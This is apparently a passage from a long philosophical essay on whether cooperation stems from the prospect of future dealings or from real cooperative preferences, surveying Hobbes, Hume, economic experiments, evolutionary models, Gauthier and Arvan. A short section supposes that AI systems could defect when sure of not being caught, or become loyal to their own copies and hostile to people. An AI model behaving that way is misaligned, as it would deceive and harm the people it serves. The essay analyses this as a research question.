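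The Foole only needs good evidence that the risk is small enough for the gain, even if, as Hobbes might say, nobody can ever be sure of getting away with breaking an agreement. Someone who destroys the only record of a debt, for example, isn't relying on luck. Hobbes's argument also rests on everyone's need for allies, so it gives no reason for honesty to an agent that doesn't need them.

In section IX of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy but "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer that would convince someone who thinks this reasoning needs one.

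Part of Hume's response resembles Hobbes's. He says that knaves who mean to cheat moderately and in secret give in to some larger temptation and lose their reputation for good. But his main point is that most decent people find treachery repugnant, and that peace of mind and a sense of their own integrity matter more to them than money. If cheating would bother Rose more than the 2 points would please her, she will be honest even when *q* is 0.

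Cheating would trouble her only if she already cared about being honest, so her honesty is not just a means to peace of mind. Hume's answer therefore works for people who already have a cooperative preference, but it gives the knave no reason to acquire one.

### What people do in a last round

At least for small temptations, experiments can test Glaucon's claim that people behave justly only under compulsion. The simplest test is to tell people that a round is the last and see whether they still cooperate. But those who stop may do so because they expect their partner to stop, not because they were cooperating strategically all along.

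*Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) offers a way to separate these explanations. In its main treatment, 30 pairs of people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. After each round there was a 60% chance of another. Before learning whether the current round was the last, both players said what they would do if it was and if it wasn't. In each case, second movers also said what they would do if the first mover cooperated and if the first mover defected, so they didn't have to guess the first mover's choice.

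Averaged over both players, the cooperation rate was 48% in non-final rounds and 15% in final rounds. The table shows how the second movers responded.

| What the second mover chose | Share of choices | Share of cooperative acts |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% | 0% |
| Return cooperation unless the round is the last | 33% | 57% |
| Return cooperation even in the last round | 6% | 14% |
| Always cooperate | 5% | 17% |
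| Other combinations | 13% | 12% |

Most cooperation by second movers was therefore strategic. But 21% of their choices were to return a first mover's cooperation in the last round, when defecting would have earned them another €1.65 and nobody could have retaliated. This contradicts Glaucon, though the stakes were much smaller than the kingdom in his story. The estimates are also rough. With only 30 second movers, 6% of choices is equivalent to about two people, and each pair played only one repeated game, so they had little chance to learn.

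The strategic players depended on others who had a cooperative preference. With the payoffs in this game, grim trigger requires a continuation probability of at least 0.61, slightly above the actual 0.6, so two players who knew each other to be self-interested could not have sustained cooperation. A self-interested second mover could gain by cooperating only if some first movers would still cooperate in the last round with a partner who had treated them well. Reuben and Suetens calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, fewer than 3% of first movers had to be willing to do this. As in the model by Kreps and colleagues, a few people with a cooperative preference can make cooperation worthwhile for many self-interested players.

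*Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) used a repeated game to test why people do favours. In each round, a computer drew a payoff for each of two players, such as a loss of 20 points for one and a gain of 90 for the other. The payoffs took effect only if both players accepted them, so accepting a loss was a favour to the partner. Each game lasted at least six rounds, and from the sixth on, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

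A self-interested player who expects favours in return should accept losses up to a limit that doesn't depend on how much the partner gains. An altruist should accept larger losses when the partner gains more, and someone who rewards kindness should accept larger losses for a partner who has been kind. In an experiment with 132 New York University students, 98 responded only to their own payoff. Another 26 also considered the partner's payoff, and only about five clearly responded to the partner's past kindness.

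This does not quite show that the 98 were selfish, because a person who thinks friends should do each other small favours might also accept any loss up to 20 points without considering how much the friend would gain. Kindness also had a slower effect. Among pairs who stayed together for ten games, players whose partners had been kinder in the first five tended to accept larger losses in the last five. The published version (2014) describes this as a subtler way that past kindness affects behaviour.

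The last rounds are better evidence about these students' motives. When players changed partners after each game and knew which round was the last, they accepted 19.4% of losses before the last round and 11.2% in it. So the rate fell by about two-fifths when the other player could no longer return the favour. Some of the remaining favours may have been habit. Cabral and colleagues note that people may apply strategies from everyday life, where they usually meet again, to laboratory games where they will not.

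### Do generous people cooperate more?

Another approach is to measure generosity in one setting and cooperation in another. In *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014), students in the Boston area played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. The computer reversed one move in eight at random. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the session. Afterwards, 240 of the students played a dictator game, in which each could share $6 with a stranger who had no way to respond. Just under half gave something.

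When cooperation gave the partner only 3 units, permanent defection was the only equilibrium. In those sessions, students who gave money to the stranger cooperated about 16 percentage points more often than students who gave nothing. When the partner gained more and cooperation could be an equilibrium, the two groups showed no clear difference. If anything, the students who kept the whole $6 were less likely to defect in every round. Generosity seems to have mattered when cooperating required a sacrifice, but self-interest was enough reason to cooperate when it didn't.

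The students' own explanations support this. When they rated their reasons for cooperating, about three-quarters or more rated their own long-run earnings above helping the partner. And not everyone who defected did so out of shrewd self-interest. In the sessions where cooperation was most valuable, Dreber and colleagues estimate that 23% of players always defected, which earned about 30% less than the best strategies.

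Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, found a similar pattern among 162 students in Spain. They grouped students by how much they gave in a dictator game and how well they scored on a reasoning test, then paired students within each group. The more generous students cooperated more in the first few of ten single encounters. In ten-round games with the same partner, all the groups eventually reached similarly high levels of cooperation. Better reasoners cooperated less in single encounters but more in the first of the longer games, as one would expect if they were quicker to see when cooperation was worthwhile.

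But a gift to a stranger may be the wrong measure. Many people who don't wish to give money away still don't want to cheat someone who has just trusted them. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, measured this preference directly. In experiments with 1,074 students in Germany, they asked what each would do in a single encounter if the other player cooperated. They classed the 44% who would cooperate in return as prosocial and the rest as selfish. Most of the students then played twenty repeated games in groups they knew to be all prosocial, all selfish or mixed.

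The table shows how often players cooperated in the first round of a game. With these payoffs, self-interested players can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least 0.67.

| Group | Continuation probability 0.6 | Continuation probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish | 18% | 40% |
| Mixed | 35% | 67% |
| All prosocial | 72% | 85% |

Preferences made a large difference even when self-interest alone could support cooperation. They also made a difference when nobody knew how the groups had been formed. In that case, at a continuation probability of 0.6, prosocial groups cooperated 68% of the time and selfish groups 22%.

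The mixed groups help explain why Dreber and colleagues found so little. At a continuation probability of 0.6, cooperation in mixed groups fell over the twenty games to nearly the level of the selfish groups. People who want to cooperate only with cooperators will defect if they keep meeting defectors, so their behaviour in a randomly matched group may not show their preference.

Kölle and colleagues classified people by their choice in a very similar game, so they may partly have picked out those who habitually cooperate in such games. But the prosocial students were no worse at reasoning. They were also more willing to follow an arbitrary rule that lost them money, which suggests that some of them care about following a norm and not about their partner's welfare.

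### How much each motive accounts for

The experiment by Reuben and Suetens gives the most direct estimate for ongoing relationships. A little over half of the second movers' cooperation was purely strategic, and just under a third came from people who cooperated with a cooperative partner whether or not there would be another round. The drop in favours in the New York experiment suggests a smaller strategic share, about two-fifths. A strategic player has nothing to gain from cooperating in a single encounter with a stranger, yet more than two-fifths of the German students were willing to return a stranger's cooperation. All these figures come from student volunteers playing for small sums, and the shares would probably change with the size of the temptation to defect.

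The two shares also can't simply be added, because some cooperation requires both motives. Suppose Rose and Bill each have a discount factor (δ) of 0.4 and count each dollar the other receives as worth 20 cents of their own. Mutual cooperation is worth 3.6 a round to each of them, mutual defection 1.2, and cheating a cooperator 5. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least (5 − 3.6)/(5 − 1.2), or about 0.37, so they can cooperate. If they cared nothing for each other, δ would have to be at least 0.5, and they could not.

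In a known last round, both would defect, since 5 is more than 3.6. An experimenter would then classify their earlier cooperation as purely strategic, even though it depended on their caring about each other. Removing future rounds can therefore end cooperation even between people who have a real but weak cooperative preference.

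## How a useful strategy could become a valued end

Hume's two farmers help each other without any kindness, because each expects help in return. After thirty harvests, though, they may well be friends. If one died, the other might bring in his widow's corn, knowing that she has no labour to offer in return. The prospect of future harvests explains why the farmers began helping each other, but it wouldn't explain why the survivor helps the widow.

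Natural selection might have given people feelings that make them good long-term partners. A person might also start cooperating because it is useful and later come to value it for its own sake. Or a taste for cooperating might spread because people who have it do better than those who don't, even in single encounters.

### Feelings that carry out a strategy

In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection can favour helping an unrelated individual if the help requires little sacrifice, benefits the recipient a lot, and is likely to be returned. Individuals that help everyone lose out to cheats, so selection favours those that respond to how their partners treat them. Trivers proposed that in humans, emotions produce many of these responses.

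In his lecture handout *Emotions about People, Part 1*, the psychologist Steven Pinker matches emotions to the moves of tit for tat. Liking someone leads a person to cooperate first, gratitude to return a favour, and anger to stop helping a cheat. Guilt makes a cheat compensate the victim, which can restore cooperation. Emotion Researcher's *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* adds that expecting to feel guilty keeps people from cheating in the first place.

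Reciprocity needn't involve much calculation. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment with flycatchers, small birds that drive off owls by attacking them together. Of 32 pairs, 30 attacked an owl near neighbours that had helped them earlier, two stayed at their nests, and none helped neighbours that had not helped them. An animal could reciprocate through emotional bookkeeping, feeling warmer or cooler towards each partner instead of keeping an exact record of favours.

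A feeling of this kind can turn a means into an end. Gratitude may exist because it brought our ancestors more help, but a grateful person wants the benefactor to do well and need not think about future help. Similarly, a hungry person wants food, not the survival of their genes. The surviving farmer's affection for his old neighbour doesn't disappear when the neighbour can no longer return his help, and it may extend to the widow.

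Trivers's theory predicts that such feelings produce a real but conditional concern for others, which is strongest towards friends and weaker when helping requires a greater sacrifice. Selection also favours people who fake gratitude or guilt, and others who are good at spotting the fakes.

The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions also benefit people by being visible. Suppose an owner needs a manager for a distant shop, where nobody would detect theft. A self-interested manager would steal, and the owner can foresee this. A manager who would feel too guilty to steal can get the job, but only if the owner can recognise that tendency to feel guilt. The signs of it therefore have to be hard to fake, as blushing is.

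In Frank's theory, cheats survive because recognizing them takes effort. Suppose checking a partner's character lowers a cooperator's score by half a point, and a cooperator who checks always finds another cooperator. With the usual payoffs, she gets 2.5 points. If she doesn't check, she gets 3 from a cooperator and 0 from a cheat, which also averages 2.5 if five-sixths of the population are cooperators. If the share rises above that, cooperators stop checking and cheats prosper, but if it falls below, cooperators check and cheats can only pair with one another, getting 1 point each. The population therefore stays near five-sixths cooperators.

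In a later experiment, Frank and two colleagues let strangers talk for half an hour before playing a single prisoner's dilemma. The players predicted each other's choices better than chance, as the theory requires. But the conversations may have changed what the players wanted to do, so the result is only partial evidence that people can judge each other's character.

### Generosity as insurance against a second meeting

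*Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of travellers who tip waiters in countries they never plan to revisit. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) asked whether selection for reciprocity alone could produce this behaviour.

The simulation had 500 agents per generation and ran for 10,000 generations. It paired the agents and assigned each pair either a single prisoner's dilemma or a repeated one. Each agent saw a cue that tended to be higher in repeated games, but the cues for the two kinds of game overlapped, so no agent could be certain which kind it was playing. An agent could play tit for tat or defect in every round. Agents that earned more left more offspring.

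In the first set of simulations, the agents correctly calculated which kind of game was more likely. How often they cooperated when they believed the game was a single round could evolve, and it started near zero in the first generation.

Suppose cooperating costs 1 point and gives the partner 3. In a single round, cooperating loses a player 1 point whatever the partner does. In a repeated game averaging *n* rounds against tit for tat, steady cooperation earns 2*n* points and steady defection earns 3. Cooperating is therefore better if the chance that the game is a repeated one exceeds

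1/(2n − 2).

The table compares this break-even chance with the results, for simulations in which half the games were repeated.

| Chance that a belief in a single round is wrong | Average length of a repeated game | Break-even chance | Cooperation that evolved despite the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 12.5% | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 5.6% | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 5.6% | 47% |

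These agents' behaviour doesn't require a preference for cooperating, even though they cooperated when they believed they would never meet their partner again. They believed this only in the sense that they thought a single round was more likely than not, and a selfish player who knew there was a 16% chance of a ten-round relationship would cooperate too. *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile* (Zimmermann and Efferson, 2017) likewise finds that behaviour in this kind of model matches that of an unbiased, rational agent.

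In the second set of simulations, the agents always defected when they believed the game was a single round, but evolution could change how much evidence they needed to believe this. They evolved to need a lot. With the same 3-to-1 benefit, they cooperated in about 60% of single encounters and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. They remained as self-interested as their ancestors, and would have defected against anyone they were sure they would not meet again.

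These results don't explain real concern for others unless we add Trivers's idea that people's feelings lead them to follow the strategy. Delton and colleagues also suggest this, saying that natural selection may have produced motives that make people generous even when they can see no possible gain. The simulations show why such motives could be advantageous, but nothing in them represents wanting a partner to do well.

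The effect also depends on which strategies the agents can use. *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation* (Zefferman, 2013) reran the simulations with more strategies. In one version, agents could defect in the first round, cooperate in the second, and keep cooperating with partners who did the same. Some agents also forgave a single defection. Cooperation in single encounters almost disappeared at all 750 combinations of settings, including those where it had been common.

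The reason is that when partners are forgiving, a player loses little by defecting in the first round, even in a long relationship. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, reply that their model predicts this. If defecting first is best even with someone you will certainly meet again, you lose nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a single encounter. Their model assumes that people already open long relationships by cooperating, and is meant to predict how such people will treat strangers.

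That is a fair defence of the model, but it narrows what the model explains. Zefferman's agents could cooperate for years with an established partner and still cheat every new one. Zimmermann and Efferson also point out that the model's agents can't adjust their behaviour when they learn more about how long a relationship will last, and that generosity to strangers doesn't reliably evolve if they can. People often learn such things, for example when a new neighbour mentions that she is moving away next month.

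### Habits carried over from long relationships

People might also learn to be generous to strangers from their own repeated dealings with the same people. Peysakhovich and Rand tested this in *Habits of Virtue* (2016) with 96 people at Harvard. Each played about fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. After each round, one group had a 7/8 chance of playing another with the same partner, while the other group had a 1/8 chance and a slightly larger temptation to defect. Grim trigger requires a continuation probability of at least 0.25 with the first group's payoffs and 0.4 with the second's, so only the first group could sustain cooperation.

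Everyone then played several single-round games, without learning the results between decisions. In the dictator game, people from the long games gave away 22.7% of their money and people from the short games gave 9.5%. When a partner had trusted them with money, the long-game group returned 33.7% and the short-game group returned 22.1%. Differences in wealth can't explain these gaps, because the researchers gave the short-game group a larger starting sum and it finished slightly richer.

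Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether people from the long games gave more only because they had concluded that the others in the room were nice and deserved kindness. They repeated the dictator game online with 237 Americans, who knew that the recipient had not taken part in the earlier games. These participants still gave more after long games (27.4%) than after short ones (16.5%). In a separate laboratory experiment, people who had played long games were also more willing to pay to punish selfishness toward others.

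These differences are large for less than an hour's experience. But the laboratory experiment had no group that skipped the first stage, so long games may have made people more generous or short games may have made them less so. Because participants saw no results during the second stage, it is also unclear whether the habit would have lasted after a few losses.

The participants also answered three puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Among the 65 who got at least one wrong, those who had played long games were clearly more generous. Among the 31 who got all three right, the difference was not statistically significant. Peysakhovich and Rand take this as evidence that the long games changed people's intuitive responses, giving them a habit of cooperating that careful thinkers are better at overriding.

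Related experiments have tried to isolate intuition by making people decide quickly. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to a shared fund under time pressure than when they had to wait. Some later studies found the same and others found no effect. Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of the original experiments together in 2017, and contributions were 0.4 percentage points lower under time pressure.

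About two-thirds of the people under time pressure in those laboratories missed the deadline. Among those who kept to the time rules, the quick deciders contributed about 10 points more. But people who decide quickly may differ from those who don't, so excluding those who missed the deadline loses the comparability that random assignment provided. The evidence that intuition favours cooperation is therefore weak. The explanation in terms of intuition depends on that evidence, but the dictator-game results don't.

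Evonomics, an economics website, describes a model in which the best strategy is to cooperate by default but occasionally check whether one can get away with defecting. Checking is less worthwhile in societies that reward cooperation more strongly. An agent using this strategy could go for years without cheating anyone, but it would start once it checked and found that it could cheat safely.

### Why usefulness alone may not make a value last

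Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the brain's systems of motivation, doubts that people come to value kindness simply because it has been useful to them. He points out that people drop habits when their circumstances change. As a child he didn't drive, because it was illegal and dangerous, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. People don't keep wearing winter coats in the tropics just because the coats were useful at home. If people were kind only because kindness had been useful, they should stop being kind when it was no longer useful.

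Byrnes accepts that an old habit can survive if a person never thinks of an alternative, but everyone has thought of being selfish. He also notes that people don't turn most useful practices into moral rules. Using a bookmark is nearly always a good idea, for example, but nobody thinks it's immoral not to use one. In his view, people treat kindness differently because they have innate drives to care for children, enjoy company and win the approval of those they admire. The drive for approval leads them to adopt the norms of the people around them as their own.

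Matthew Barnett, who debated the question with Byrnes, suggests that people come to see some useful rules as moral ones because holding moral rules makes a person more trustworthy. People would rather leave their belongings with someone who thinks stealing is wrong than with someone who merely finds it unprofitable. This is close to Frank's theory and may explain why moral convictions are useful. But a person can't acquire a conviction just by seeing that it would be useful, so something else has to produce it.

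The objection most weakens the idea that learning alone turns a strategy into a value. The results for careful thinkers at Harvard fit the objection, though 31 people are too few to settle the matter. It does little to weaken Trivers's theory, because people don't lose an inherited drive when they notice that it has stopped being useful; people with plenty to eat, for example, still enjoy sugar.

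### When a preference for cooperating spreads

Economists have also modelled selection among preferences directly. In these models, people act on their preferences, and their payoffs determine how common those preferences become. A preference can therefore spread even if the people who have it are not trying to maximise their payoffs.

Suppose one person in ten prefers to cooperate with others who share that preference, and everyone else is selfish. Each pair plays a single round with the usual payoffs. If the cooperators can recognise one another, they cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. If they can't, suppose they cooperate with everyone. The table gives the average payoffs.

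| | Cooperators | Selfish people |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences hidden, random meetings | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Preferences visible, random meetings | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Preferences hidden, 60% of meetings with one's own kind and the rest random | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Cooperators become rarer in the first case and more common in the other two. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a more general result in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). If people can see each other's preferences and meet at random, a population is stable only if its members achieve the highest payoff available to a pair who act alike. In a single prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, that means mutual cooperation. If preferences are hidden, a stable population must play an equilibrium of the original game, which in this case is mutual defection.

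Visibility helps only those who withhold cooperation from selfish people. Someone who visibly cooperated with everyone would still average 0.3 points. So the preference that spreads is closer to a wish to deal fairly with fair people than to concern for everyone's welfare.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, in *Homo Moralis* (2013), asked which preferences are stable when nobody can see them but like tends to meet like. Let *r* be the probability that a person with a rare preference meets someone who shares it. The stable preference gives a weight of 1 − *r* to a person's own payoff, and a weight of *r* to what they would get if the other player made the same choice. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 to such a person, and defecting is worth

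5(1 − r) + 1 × r = 5 − 4r.

The person prefers to cooperate once *r* exceeds one-half. If *r* is zero, the stable preference is ordinary selfishness. In between, people partly ask what would happen if everyone did the same, a familiar moral question. Relatives often meet others who share their preferences, and so may neighbours who grew up with the same teaching.

Neither result depends on patience, because every encounter is a single round. Long relationships may help people find out what others want, but a patient, selfish partner can imitate a cooperative one for years. So if cooperative preferences spread in this way, the shadow of the future may have contributed little.

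### Competition between groups

In *A Cooperative Species* (2011), the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argue that repeated dealings can't explain most human cooperation. They emphasise strong reciprocity, a willingness to cooperate with others who cooperate and to punish those who don't, even at a personal loss that nobody will make up.

One objection concerns larger groups. If a hunting party of 20 can punish a shirker only by ceasing to cooperate, everyone suffers for one person's failure. If each member accidentally fails to cooperate 5% of the time, at least one will fail in about 64% of hunts, so a strategy as strict as grim trigger would soon end the cooperation. Targeted sanctions avoid this, but someone has to bear the burden of imposing them.

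Gintis had raised another difficulty in 2000. Cooperation matters most when a famine or a war threatens to destroy a group, but that is also when its members are least likely to meet again, so a group of purely self-interested people would then fall apart. For example, with the usual payoffs, grim trigger supports cooperation between fully patient players if the chance of another round is 95%, but not if a famine reduces it to 40%.

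In Bowles and Gintis's alternative, strong reciprocators do worse than selfish members of their own group, but groups with more of them are better at surviving crises and winning wars. The preference spreads if this advantage outweighs the disadvantage within each group. For that to happen, groups must compete often enough and stay different from one another, so that cooperators mostly benefit other cooperators. Bowles estimated from archaeological and ethnographic records that war caused about 14% of deaths among early human groups, but other researchers dispute how common war was.

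A preference that spread through war might not extend to outsiders. In simulations published in 2007, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Bowles found that altruism towards one's own group and hostility towards other groups could evolve together, but neither was likely to evolve alone. For example, someone with both traits would share food with a neighbour they barely knew and attack a stranger from the next valley.

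*Super-additive cooperation* reports that when people can choose how much to help, instead of only whether to, neither repeated dealings nor group competition reliably supports cooperation by itself, though the two can do more in combination. This weakens the case for explaining cooperation by either one alone. The shadow of the future may explain how people came to care about their friends and partners better than it explains why they are decent to strangers.

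### Minds that did not evolve

These theories make different predictions about a mind that natural selection did not shape, such as an AI system. If human kindness depends on inherited drives, as Trivers and Byrnes think, a mind without such drives could understand reciprocity perfectly and never feel grateful. It would cooperate as long as that served its other goals. Its makers would have to design or train it to care about others. Byrnes believes that kindness based only on self-interest would not be enough to make a highly capable AI system safe.

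The model by Delton and colleagues implies that such a mind would be generous when it couldn't rule out a valuable relationship. With the model's 3-to-1 ratio of benefit to cost, even a 0.5% chance of a relationship expected to last 100 rounds would make cooperation worthwhile. But a mind that predicted the future better would more often find that the chance was lower than that, and would then defect.

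If habits carry over, a system that learned mostly from long relationships should at first treat strangers well too. Careful reasoning might then weaken the habit, as it may have done at Harvard. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated less at the lowest discount factor when it reasoned at length. But it had been told to maximise its own score, so this doesn't show whether reasoning would change a system's goals.

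The results on preference evolution apply to any population in which success determines which preferences become common, including AI systems that developers copy or discard. Cooperative preferences could spread if others could inspect them reliably, or if copies of a system mostly dealt with one another. (Whether a far-sighted agent would choose such preferences for itself is a separate question.) But copies that cooperated with one another might not cooperate with people. Choi and Bowles's simulations suggest that if developers kept the systems that did best in competition between teams, those systems might be loyal to their own team and hostile to everyone else.

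## Would a far-sighted agent endorse cooperative preferences on reflection?

Natural selection, habit and upbringing can give people cooperative preferences that they never chose. A person endorses such a preference on reflection if they still approve of it after informed and careful thought. If long horizons explain why people endorse caring for others, agents who think further ahead should find more reason to be cooperative. They should also care mostly about those who can affect them later.

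### Seeing more of the consequences

Early chess programs sometimes took a pawn with the queen because they did not look far enough ahead to see that they would lose the queen on the next move. In *Ethics for Machines*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues that cheating is often a mistake of this kind, because among intelligent agents someone will probably discover it and retaliate. He concludes that an agent with a longer planning horizon is more likely to be honest.

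The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives some support to the idea that a far-sighted agent would endorse cooperative preferences. Suppose Bill uses grim trigger, and Rose adds up her payoffs without discounting, but only as far ahead as she can see. Over one round, cheating earns her 5 points and cooperating 3, so she cheats. Over two rounds, both earn 6. Over three, cheating earns 7 and cooperating 9, so she cooperates. If Bill takes ten rounds to notice, cooperating earns her more only if she looks more than 20 rounds ahead.

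But deeper planning makes Rose honest only if cheating would lead to a loss she can foresee. If Bill will never notice the cheating, looking further ahead only confirms that it is safe. If the game has a known last round, looking further ahead lets her work out that cooperation will unravel.

Hall's argument also depends on how intelligent an agent is relative to its neighbours, because clever neighbours are better at detecting cheating and a clever cheat is better at hiding it. Hall adds that an agent that can't predict the results of a particular act can still follow a general rule, such as "honesty is the best policy". That is good advice for an agent that can't identify the exceptions, but Hume's sensible knave can identify some of them, and an agent with more foresight could identify more.

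Hall also expects self-interested AI systems to benefit from being nice. In Axelrod's computer tournaments, programs played the prisoner's dilemma and the successful ones became more common. Hall says the strategy that emerges from a population is often slightly nicer than average, because agents that use it find one another and cooperate, but a much nicer strategy would be exploited. A system that understood this would try to be a little nicer than its neighbours, and could prove its intentions by publishing the code that specifies its goals.

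This gives a system reason to cooperate only as much as its neighbours will reward. But if it published its goals, its neighbours could tell whether it was a cooperator or a cheat before dealing with it, and this could change what they reward. The philosopher David Gauthier had already based a theory of morality on the advantages of being recognisable as a cooperator.

### Choosing to become a conditional cooperator

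In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier considers agents who may care nothing for each other and asks what kind of agent it is best to be. An exploiter always does whatever benefits it most at the time. A conditional cooperator keeps to a fair arrangement with anyone it expects to do the same, even if it could gain by cheating, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argues that a rational agent would choose to become a conditional cooperator, because people will not make agreements with someone they recognize as an exploiter.

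The argument covers single encounters, with no later rounds to discourage cheating. Suppose people meet at random for one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that an exploiter fools a conditional cooperator into cooperating. In all other cases, both players defect and get 1.

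A conditional cooperator then averages

r[3p + (1 − p)] + (1 − r)(1 − q) = 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q,

and an exploiter averages

r[5q + (1 − q)] + (1 − r) = 1 + 4rq.

The conditional cooperator does at least as well when 2rp ≥ (1 + 3r)q, or

p/q ≥ (1 + 3r)/(2r).

The table gives this minimum ratio and, as an example, the average payoffs when *p* is 80% and *q* is 20%.

| Share of conditional cooperators | Minimum p/q | Conditional cooperator's average | Exploiter's average |
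|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.42 | 1.72 |

When conditional cooperators are rare, they seldom meet one another, so they have to be very good at avoiding exploiters. Even when they make up nearly the whole population, they must recognise each other at least twice as often as exploiters fool them.

As in the models of evolving preferences, patience plays no direct part in the argument. It matters only if changing one's character takes effort now and brings benefits later. But the argument depends on others being able to recognize the agent's character easily.

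The argument also takes the rest of the population as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that it may apply only to one rational agent joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, *r* depends on what they choose. With the figures in the table, an agent does better as a conditional cooperator than as an exploiter if more than a fifth of the others become conditional cooperators, and worse if fewer do. A population could end up with all conditional cooperators or all exploiters, and, as with the folk theorem, rationality doesn't determine which.

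### Looking trustworthy

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects that an agent would do better still by looking like a conditional cooperator and cheating. He reports Gauthier's answer that people are too easy to read to keep up such a deception.

Whether that answer works depends on how good the disguise is. If half the population are conditional cooperators, as in the third row of the table, and one exploiter learns to deceive them with probability *m*, that exploiter averages 1 + 2*m*. This is more than the conditional cooperators' average of 1.70 when *m* is above 35%. If every exploiter learned to fool conditional cooperators 40% of the time, *p*/*q* would fall to 2, and exploiters would do better than conditional cooperators in any mixed population.

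The strangers in Frank's experiment judged character better than chance, but that may not be enough to make conditional cooperation worthwhile. If each conditional cooperator independently spots another 80% of the time, both do so in only 64% of their meetings. The disposition is then worth having only if exploiters fool them less than 32% of the time. AI systems that published their goals might easily meet this standard, provided others could check that the published code was the code running.

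Parfit has a further objection that applies even if nobody can deceive anyone. Being trustworthy is useful while a person is negotiating an agreement, but it may stop being useful once the agreement has to be kept. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer has already received a neighbour's help after promising to help with the neighbour's harvest, and plans to emigrate right after that harvest. The farmer had to be trustworthy to get the neighbour's help, but would now benefit from losing that disposition for a week.

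Gauthier responds that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit rejects this with a story about two people on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, and the other avoids slavery by becoming someone who ignores threats. Just after a rescue party lands, the first, in a careless moment, threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. The second person had good reason to acquire the disposition, but it would be absurd to act on it now and die.

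Gauthier also argues that people would be better off if they believed his theory of rationality. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true, and credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a sharper version of this objection. Gauthier first assumed the ordinary theory, that a rational act is the one expected to be best for the agent, and argued that it implies people should adopt his theory instead. But the two theories conflict, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, what it implies is no evidence for Gauthier's.

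These objections don't refute all of Gauthier's argument. A self-interested agent whose motives others could read would have good reason to become trustworthy, and if it changed thoroughly, it would stop looking for opportunities to change back. Such an agent can therefore endorse acquiring a cooperative preference on reflection. Whether it should still approve of the preference once it is no longer useful is a separate question.

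### Bargaining with one's possible selves

People also have to plan for changes in what they want. Arvan (2020), in *Neurofunctional Prudence and Morality*, uses this to argue that prudence leads to fairness. Wrongdoing sometimes brings terrible regret, so prudent people learn to treat it as a risk never worth taking. They want to make choices they won't regret, but they can't know who they will become. A selfish person may become devoted to others, as Saint Augustine did, and the pursuit of fame may turn a considerate person into a narcissist.

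Arvan proposes that the agent act only on aims that every possible future self could accept. Selfish future selves would reject ruinous sacrifices, and those who cared about strangers or animals would reject cruelty to them. An agreement among all these selves would therefore be a fair compromise with everyone the agent might come to care about. Arvan derives four principles from this: avoiding coercion, helping those who want help, settling conflicts by fair negotiation, and developing a character that reliably does these things.

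Unlike most arguments from self-interest, this one covers animals, which will never return a favour. But it gives unlikely future selves as much weight as likely ones, whereas ordinary prudence weights them by probability. Suppose a factory farmer thinks there is a 1% chance of becoming a vegetarian who would pay $2 million to undo the past. The expected regret is $20,000, and the farm may earn far more.

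In an earlier book, *Rightness as Fairness* (2016), Arvan argued against such bets by claiming that a choice has infinitely many possible good outcomes and infinitely many bad ones, so its total expected value is zero. But infinity minus infinity has no defined value. The later book argues instead that criminals tend to go to prison and dictators often end up dead or deposed. It allows for possible exceptions, such as dictators and business leaders who never suffer for what they did, and people who get away with never returning favours. In these cases, a long time horizon gives an agent no reason to be decent.

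Greater foresight could even weaken the argument. Arvan suggests in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that AI systems with enough processing power to simulate different futures could make better moral choices than people do. But an agent seeks agreement among its possible selves because it doesn't know which of them it will become. An agent that could predict its own values would have to satisfy only the selves it was likely to become. If all of those were selfish, better prediction would remove its reason to be fair.

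### One's later self as another person

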